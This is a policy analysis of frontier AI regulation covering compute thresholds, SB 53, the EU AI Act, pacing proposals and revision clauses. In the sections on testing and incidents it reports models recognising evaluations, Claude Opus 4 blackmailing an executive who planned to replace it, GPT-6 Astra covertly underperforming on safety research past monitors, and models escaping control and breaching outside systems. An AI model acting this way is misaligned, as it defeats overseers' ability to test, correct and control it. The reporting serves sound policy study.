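The laws define catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, which suggests that the compute threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach the same capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation assumes the opposite when it says the category of covered models should stay small. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It would have an official set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. But the official could only raise the threshold, although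 more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it.

A threshold that only moves up could still make sense if a model's danger depends on what is already available. The FRONTIER Act counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help is not publicly available. Once free models can give a certain kind of help, another model that gives it adds little risk, and defenders have had time to prepare. On this view, the threshold should follow the newest capabilities, which usually appear first in the largest models. The argument is weaker for harms that defenders cannot prepare for in a year or two, which may include biological weapons.

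Legislators could also define frontier models by performance instead of setting a compute threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the cutoff rises as models improve. At the example's rates, last year's largest runs used a quarter as much compute as this year's, and matching their performance now takes a third of the compute it took then. A model a year behind therefore needs about a twelfth of the compute of today's largest. With the largest runs at $10^{27}$ operations, the cutoff is roughly equivalent to $8 \times 10^{25}$, a little below California's threshold. In a year that equivalent will be four times higher, while SB 53's threshold will still be $10^{26}$. However, somebody has to measure performance, and a developer cannot be sure before training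 whether its model will qualify.

### The case for a rough first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can tell months before training which duties will apply and budget for them. Capabilities can be tested only once a model is at least partly trained.

Compute is also easier to observe than other inputs. Ansari's paper on hardware points out that large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. Data and algorithms can be copied without leaving such traces. To bill customers, cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each one uses. But regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and none has an independent way to check them.

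Few defenders claim that a FLOP count can identify dangerous models by itself. Ansari accepts it as a first screen that should lead to closer examination, and so do most of the critics he discusses, although he reports that Sara Hooker doubts that training compute and risk have any stable relation. A screen only has to be easy to apply and miss few of the models that matter. If developers above the threshold only have to test their models and publish the results, including a harmless model by mistake puts little burden on a large company, whereas a missed model may go untested. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat too low, provided that the duties are light or developers can easily escape them, as the EU's rebuttal is meant to allow.

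A compute threshold should miss fewer models if it is combined with measures of company size. A company that reaches a high capability by distilling models or by using a lot of compute to produce answers is likely to have large revenues or research budgets, even if no single training run is large. The combined test would still miss a small group that adapts a powerful open model with little money, unless the thresholds were low enough to include thousands of harmless developers.

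### The dispute over $10^{25}$

This became a public dispute in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a Politico story about a confidential bill, obtained by Politico, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework it had been promoting since June. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

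David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the compute threshold the day after Politico's story. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether $10^{25}$ was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at around $10^{27}$, a hundred times the proposed threshold. His main economic argument, as EconoTimes reports it, is that compliance has fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb more easily than a small one.

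The figure of $10^{27}$ is plausible. Grok 3's training compute was above $10^{26}$ in February 2025, and 21 months of fourfold annual growth would bring the largest runs above $10^{27}$. So Sacks is right that $10^{25}$ no longer marks the frontier, and it had already stopped doing so by mid-2025, when Epoch AI counted 33 models above it.

Anthropic, however, justifies the number by its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, not as a marker of the frontier. It adds that this amount may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might be better. If efficiency triples each year, a $10^{25}$ model today can do roughly what a $10^{26}$ model could do two years ago. The real disagreement is therefore whether models at that level are dangerous enough to regulate. Sacks's comparison with $10^{27}$ does not address this, and Anthropic's framework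 does not give the evidence behind its figure.

The effect on small firms depends mostly on the other condition. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would fall outside Anthropic's framework whatever it trained. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that the combined test covered only a small number of companies. If the draft bill keeps both conditions, as the company's statement implies, Sacks's warning about start-ups does not hold for now.

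His point about "eventually" is stronger. The framework adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation but not for the industry's growth, so more companies will pass it as AI revenues rise. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave annual revenue of about $100 million as one example of a suitable threshold. Eleven months later the company proposed $500 million, the same amount as in California's law. Dollar thresholds also become outdated, and they can be copied as easily as compute thresholds.

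Both sides also have a stake in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies. Anthropic is large enough to meet the costs easily, so it would gain if those costs slowed smaller rivals. These interests are a reason to want the reasoning behind $10^{25}$ made public, though they don't settle whether either side is right about the number.

### How far the parking comparison holds

The clearest similarity between the $10^{26}$ threshold and parking rules is the thin evidence behind them. ITE's rate for fast-food restaurants at least came from 18 sites, while Biden's officials had no model above $10^{26}$ to examine. The threshold is unfounded as a measure of danger, in the sense used for parking rules, since nobody had shown that risks begin anywhere near it. It did have a sound basis as a line just above every existing model, but that basis became outdated when Grok 3 came out. The officials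 were also more candid than ITE, because they presented their figure as a stopgap, whereas ITE printed its rate to two decimal places.

States also copy one another's rules, but they have a better reason than towns did. Restaurants gain nothing from having the same parking ratio as those in the next town, whereas an AI developer sells the same model in every state. Bommasani and colleagues urge states to harmonise their laws to reduce the burden of compliance. But a mistake in a shared definition applies in every state, and no state has a different rule for comparison. New York's provision on distilled models could have shown whether such models can be regulated in practice.

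Parking requirements also shaped the evidence that planners later used to justify them, because free parking raised the demand that engineers counted. Compute thresholds could have a similar effect if developers kept their runs just below a threshold, or reported that they had. The disclosed figures would then make the threshold look like a natural boundary between ordinary and exceptional models, when the law itself had created the gap. There is no published evidence of this so far. A cluster of models at nine-tenths of a threshold would suggest it, but would be hard to detect in figures that developers supply themselves.

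Tenants and shoppers paid for parking without knowing it, and few complained. The cost of an AI threshold falls mostly on companies that know exactly what they are paying and can get a hearing in Washington, as the October dispute showed. A threshold set too high is harder to notice, because it exposes people to extra risk from models that nobody has to test, and those people do not know which models they are. Pressure on the thresholds will therefore come mainly from firms that want them raised, as happened with the export limits on computers, which the government raised repeatedly as manufacturers complained. Raising a threshold can be right if its purpose is to cover the few largest developers, but it is wrong if the purpose is to cover a dangerous capability.

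Compute thresholds also have far less built around them than parking minimums did. After decades of parking minimums, American cities had buildings, streets and leases that assumed plenty of free parking, and repeal could affect only new development. California could replace its $10^{26}$ threshold without anyone having to rebuild anything. The oldest of these laws dates from 2024, and the companies they cover replace their models every few months.

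Dependence on the thresholds can also grow elsewhere, most likely among the organisations that check compliance. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices about governance can set the course of later ones. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private organisations to assess the largest developers, and these organisations' income would depend on which developers fall into that category. According to Anthropic's framework, a mature group of independent evaluators does not exist yet. The thresholds will probably never be easier to change than they are now, before such a group has contracts to protect.

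## Fixed requirements and flexible duties in AI law

AI laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers they cover, but they set few numerical requirements for those developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, much as American meat plants write and follow their own safety plans. It does not specify which tests a company must run, what score a model must get, or when training must stop. New York, Illinois and the EU have also taken this management-based approach. In late 2026, however, the head of one AI company and a California senator proposed fixed limits on how fast developers may move.

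### What a covered developer must do

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the main duties. In more detail, a large frontier developer must:

- Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It explains how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company reviews the framework every year and publishes its reasons for any material change within 30 days.
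- Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from models that it uses internally, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

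The state defines the harm that these plans must address. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the harm must reach a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and the model must have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. SB 53 leaves the company to choose how to test for these abilities and which results should concern it.

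If two developers' models did equally badly on the same biology test, the developers could face different legal limits. One that had promised in its framework not to release a model with such a result would break the law by releasing it, while one that had promised only that a committee would consider the results could release its model after a meeting. The law therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. California could reduce this problem by saying how specific a framework must be.

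New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on published frameworks and incident reports. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The EU takes a similar approach through a code of practice, published in July 2025, that describes one way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter choose their own levels of acceptable risk, write a framework, reassess it at least once a year, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

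The EU code sets more fixed requirements than SB 53 does. Every signatory has to consider the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, but Meta, which refused, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code is therefore an optional, published way to comply, like New Zealand's acceptable solutions for builders, but it could become the rule in practice if nearly every developer uses it.

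### The argument for letting developers write the plan

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Many of these commitments predate SB 53, which Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, describes in a California State Senate press release as building on what companies had already promised voluntarily.

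Coglianese and Lazer's framework leads to the same choice, because developers use different methods and keep changing them, and a government cannot cheaply measure how much a model adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that legislators face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this by producing evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Scott Singer, the report's lead writer, also helped write the 2025 California report that first recommended this approach, so the two reports are not independent endorsements of it.

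California has developed its disclosure requirements much further than its capacity for checking. The Carnegie report acknowledges that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. US meat inspectors also had difficulty checking plants' safety plans.

### The objection that companies set their own standard

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the same point as the critics about his company's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A reader of such a report can check whether the company kept its promises, but cannot easily tell which tests it left out.

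Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework", which they say has a poor record in other industries. Publishing more would only partly help, since some details of a model's security must stay secret and others need expert interpretation. They propose outside auditors with access to confidential information, and four levels of assurance that describe how far an auditor had to rely on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. The top two, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible. They also want each audit to state its assumptions and expire automatically if an assumption stops being true, because a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

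SB 53 also has fixed wording that already looks outdated. An incident is critical if theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model causes death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. It is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone meets the definition only if it also deceives its developer in this way. In 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that experimental models had escaped its control that summer and breached systems including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents involving lost control or access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for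 Self-Improving AI* (2026). Many of these may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical incident.

AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026, would keep the form of SB 53 and add much stronger checks, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *RTFB* as "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees. The bill would also treat AI systems that build their own successors as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its sponsors to fix technical problems first. Evaluators would reduce selective reporting, but companies would still benefit from writing vague frameworks unless the state also set minimum standards for what a framework must promise.

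### Why it is hard to write a pass mark for AI

A legislature could write a performance-based rule, such as requiring a model to pass a named test before release, instead of relying on standards that developers set for themselves. Such a rule works only if the test continues to measure what it was meant to measure and the model behaves the same way during the test as outside it.

AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, quickly become useless. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

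A rough calculation shows how long a legal test based on Tier 4 would have worked. If $s$ is the share of problems solved, the odds of solving one are $s/(1-s)$. These odds rose from about 0.053 to 40.7 in 14 months. Assuming that they grew at a steady exponential rate, the time the score took to climb from 10 to 90 per cent, the range in which it best separates stronger models from weaker ones, was:

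$$14 \times \frac{\ln 9 - \ln(1/9)}{\ln 40.7 - \ln 0.053} \approx 9 \text{ months}$$

SB 53 took almost nine months to pass, from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to its enactment on 29 September. A benchmark that had just become informative when a bill was introduced could be nearly saturated by the time it was signed. Nine months is only an estimate of how long a benchmark stays informative, because progress comes in jumps and Epoch changed the questions. But a rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that solved half of Epoch's problems would have gone from covering no models to covering every leading one in little more than a year. The rule would also be based on mathematical ability, which is at best a proxy for danger.

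Another weakness of behavioural tests is that an AI model can learn to recognise them without anybody intending it. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a laboratory test. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from developers' own documents. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of test runs, up from 2.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the real working sessions used for comparison was 0.76 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 33.8 per cent of samples contained remarks showing such awareness.

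Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested may understate how often it recognises tests. In a comparison that Iyer cites from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, such remarks fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, but the rate at which the model identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent. A regulator who looked only at the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the tests had become more realistic.

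Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and there is some evidence that models do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap.

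Models can also underperform without disclosing it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research to make models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company did not find its exact cause. These were not legal tests of dangerous abilities, but if a law imposed duties only on models that scored above a threshold on such a test, a model that covertly underperformed could appear to fall below it.

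Even a perfectly candid model would be hard to test for rare disasters. If a model causes serious harm with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance that $n$ test conversations reveal nothing is:

$$P(\text{no harm seen}) = (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. At that rate, a service that handled a billion conversations a week would produce about 1,000 such harms a week. Testers can deliberately search for the worst cases, which helps, but they can't tell from that search how often those cases occur in ordinary use.

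Legislators could write a looser, performance-based rule that requires the developer to persuade an independent auditor that the model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, and that companies might carry on as before with official approval. He also thinks such a rule could act too late, when the danger is already close.

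Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined administrative process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks such a power would inevitably involve disputed judgements, but he supports it because he trusts the government more than companies to weigh the public's risks. He and Westover both write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours limits on computing, so they have an alternative to promote. Even so, the state of the science they describe makes it hard to tell a developer in advance what would pass.

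### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

Amodei's case for slowing down rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including a speed limit, but Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development.

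The speed limit is a waiting period. A developer that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei chose this kind of rule because self-improvement has no obvious dividing line. Companies have used models for years to write routine code and make chips calculate more efficiently, but a model that builds its own successor without human involvement would be dangerous. A waiting period lets lawmakers limit the process without deciding how much help from AI is too much.

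Published evidence about the length of the waiting period comes from simulations of how much time it would gain. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Dewi Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, uses the same model. The table shows the estimated delays.

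| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak support for either because both come from the same model. Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain medians. He also assumes, generously, that the rule applies from January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

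Gould and Bostock's main criticism is that a 60-day wait does not meet Amodei's own goal. He had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait gains only about four months. In their results, a 14-day wait gains about 2.6 days of delay for each day waited, and a 60-day wait gains about 2.1. If that return keeps falling, a one-year delay would need a wait of about six months or longer. Nobody has shown that a year would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China, but he supports the wait as a first step and wants it to be longer.

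Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each of its models that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would reach a critical level of ability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise the technique.

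A wait measured in days would also become stricter as AI development speeds up. If a developer finishes a better model every 120 days, a 60-day wait makes its researchers use the previous model half the time. If it finishes one every 30 days, they are always two models behind. Amodei may want this, since he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. But nobody can judge how strict a 60-day wait is without knowing how often new models appear.

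### Caps on computing for AI development

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would combine a waiting period with limits on computing. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Bonta as a sponsor. The largest developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among safety work, capability research and customers, and independent evaluators would check the reports. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing used to build more capable systems and require a minimum share for reducing risks. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

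Becker says the bill's purpose is to keep humans in control of AI. Bonta pointed to the OpenAI incidents and to the slim chance that Congress would act. Mowshowitz supports the bill, although he says he would have opposed one like it a year earlier for fear of clumsy enforcement. He now thinks AI could be building its own successors within a year and the risk of doing nothing is greater. Some critics say such bills protect the largest laboratories from competition. Mowshowitz replies that these restrictions apply only to the frontier laboratories.

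*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a particular number. Dean and Larsen want developers to log and classify every computing job, publish the totals and have an auditor check them. In their hypothetical example, a developer uses 64 per cent of its computing for capability research. In their summary of the proposal, they roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by self-improvement, by about a year. They expect the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

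*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps on AI R&D compute as about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. It suggests combining them, since a cap slows research at once while a wait has longer-term benefits. The post also distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from those that also delay public release, because a model on sale during the wait could help a competitor's researchers.

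A cap on computing for capability research depends on a definition that nobody has made precise. Dean and Larsen count any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit there are many borderline cases. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. If this training counts as capability research, the cap discourages it, and if it doesn't, companies have a reason to describe other projects as the same kind of training. Dean and Larsen also worry that developers could move research onto computers outside the reporting system. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all computing, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research could be using about 21 per cent.

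A percentage also becomes looser as computing grows. Take the developer in their example, and suppose its total computing grows 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's recent figure for capacity. If a cap cuts its research share from 64 to 15 per cent, the absolute amount of research computing returns to its old level after $t$ years, where:

$$0.15 \times 2.6^t = 0.64 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 1.5$$

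The developer would still do less research than without the cap, but after 18 months it would have as much computing power for research as when the cap began, and better algorithms to run. The same percentage allows a company with a million chips to use ten times as much research computing as one with 100,000. Like parking ratios based on floor area, the cap is based on a quantity that officials can count, whether or not the danger grows in proportion to it. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but is worried about fractional caps.

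Gan (2026) questions in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether a regulator needs to cut capability research. In the paper's economic model, a developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. Taking extra safety computing from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts research. If this is right, SB 27's minimum share for reducing risk could achieve most of what its cap would. But the starting probabilities are assumed, as is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In the model, customers can still lose less if the computing comes from capability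 research, when finishing the most capable systems sooner would add little to what they receive.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means in practice, and warns that if experts do not design workable limits now, politicians will later adopt flawed ones. Many cities adopted their parking requirements that way. The 15 per cent cap and the 60-day wait at least come with published estimates of their effects, so others can vary the assumptions and see how the estimates change.

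## How AI rules can be revised or allowed to expire

The 15 per cent cap, the 60-day wait and the compute thresholds rest on estimates that will go out of date. AI laws and bills differ on who may correct these numbers and what happens if nobody does.

### The revision clauses

| Law or proposal | Who can change what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission must amend the $10^{25}$ threshold by delegated act "when necessary" | $10^{25}$ stays |
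| California SB 53 | The state reassesses every year, but only the legislature can change $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ stays |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An official could raise $10^{26}$ but not lower it | $10^{26}$ stays |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress would stop states from regulating AI development for three years | The ban ends and states may act again |
| California SB 27 (bill) | A state office would set limits on computing and move them | The last limits presumably stay |

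The EU has the strongest revision clause on paper. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art". It names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the threshold is meant to mark the frontier.

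The EU can also reclassify individual models without changing the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. California's definition of a frontier model includes neither option.

SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. Many people had expected the $10^{26}$ threshold to change. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described it as "intended to rise over time" so that it would affect only a few systems. The first serious attempt to change California's threshold would lower it instead. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1, the December 2026 bill that would strengthen SB 53, would set it at $10^{25}$.

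The Great American AI Act would set an expiry date for a ban on state AI laws rather than for the laws themselves. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could neither write nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. If Congress passed the ban in early 2027 and it covered California's SB 53, that law would apply again in early 2030 with a training-compute threshold that Biden's officials chose in 2023. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models to exceed that threshold by then. California might have been unable to update it in the meantime, because the ban would also cover writing new laws.

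SB 27 would give the state's Office of Emergency Services the most freedom, because the office could change the limits over time. But the bill requires findings before each change, which would probably make it as slow to loosen a bad limit as to tighten a weak one. The legislature has not yet considered the bill.

### What has happened to the EU threshold

None of these clauses seems to have changed a compute threshold yet. The EU's clause has been available the longest, and many people have asked the Commission to use it.

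In 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted an official who said that the compute threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. He said that many models were probably already above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. He also said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, which is not a reason to raise it.

Most of the known pressure was to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked the Commission to quickly raise the threshold to $10^{26}$. If the Commission agreed and California passed AB 1, the EU and California would have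 exchanged thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI scientists, also supported a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

The Commission was due to brief governments on its plans at a meeting on 18 September 2025. It could amend the threshold on its own, and preferred to keep this separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. In February 2026 an internal note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It also postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could eventually make the threshold less important.

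In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The Act still set the threshold at $10^{25}$ on 27 July 2026, and no amendment seems to have followed by early December.

The delay became more expensive on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €100 million in turnover could be fined 15 per cent of it. A company of that size is more likely than a much larger one to have a model that is above the threshold but well behind the leading models.

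Part of the explanation is that Article 51(3) sets no deadline. The Commission may decide when to act if a law doesn't specify timing, as LexisNexis notes, so nobody can show that it is late. Its top priority for 2026 was the procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which had an August deadline. The Commission also has to decide what the threshold is for before it can say whether to raise or lower it, and Article 51(3) does not specify the threshold's purpose.

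A lack of information is a less convincing explanation. On 16 November the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, presented a review of technological developments to an advisory body. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A review of the threshold would need much of this information.

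### How the Digital Omnibus postponed other duties

The EU moved much faster on a different part of the Act. "High-risk" AI systems, which include some that the police use, must meet requirements such as those on data quality and documentation. The requirements for stand-alone systems were set to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements were due to apply.

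The Omnibus postponed the requirements for stand-alone systems by about 16 months, to December 2027, and the requirements for AI safety components in other regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance became a burden "heavier than expected" because preparations were late. Private standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the law, much as a New Zealand builder could by following an acceptable solution. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself how to prove that it complies.

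The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can plan for them, but if the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will again have to choose between an unworkable deadline and another delay.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay did not address the real problem, which is that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time.

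Her criticism is fair if the duties themselves are excessive, since companies will face nearly the same ones in December 2027. But if the duties are sound and only the standards were missing, it makes sense to wait for the standards. "Cosmetic" is a little harsh, though. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, softened a duty to train staff in AI and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies.

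Some products have to meet both the AI Act and older safety laws, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on this overlap "by 2 August 2027". The legislators could have amended any part of the AI Act at the same time, but they did not add a deadline to the duty in Article 51(3).

One amendment did respond to a change in technology by banning AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The recitals mention that the Act requires a regular review of its list of banned practices, but they also describe an "urgent need" created by the spread of "nudification" apps, which was probably the stronger reason for the ban.

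### Should AI rules expire?

People who want expiry dates on AI rules worry that early mistakes will become hard to undo, as parking ratios did. The Center for Data Innovation fears definitions "unmoored from technical realities", but it proposes regular updates by a federal agency instead of expiry. Because of concerns about poor enforcement, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier.

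Others worry that a sunset clause would remove safeguards just as AI becomes more dangerous. The Omnibus supports this concern. Suppose the AI Act's high-risk rules had been in force with an expiry date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took about eight months to pass, even with broad agreement that something had to change before August, and met that deadline by only six days. A renewal on the same timetable could have failed if it had been delayed by a week. It would also have come while fear of losing ground to other economies was slowing the Act, according to New York Times interviews summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Opponents could have made the rules expire by prolonging the talks.

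The better default also depends on how the rule has gone wrong.

| | The rule stays unless somebody changes it | The rule expires unless somebody renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | Firms keep paying, and have good reason to press for a change | The cost ends, along with any protection |
| Too weak | Some protection remains, and few people notice the gap | The remaining protection ends, and firms have no reason to want it back |

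Expiry helps most with rules that are too strict, but firms already complain about those rules, so they are the most likely to be corrected without an expiry date. When a weak rule expires, people are worse off unless a stricter one replaces it.

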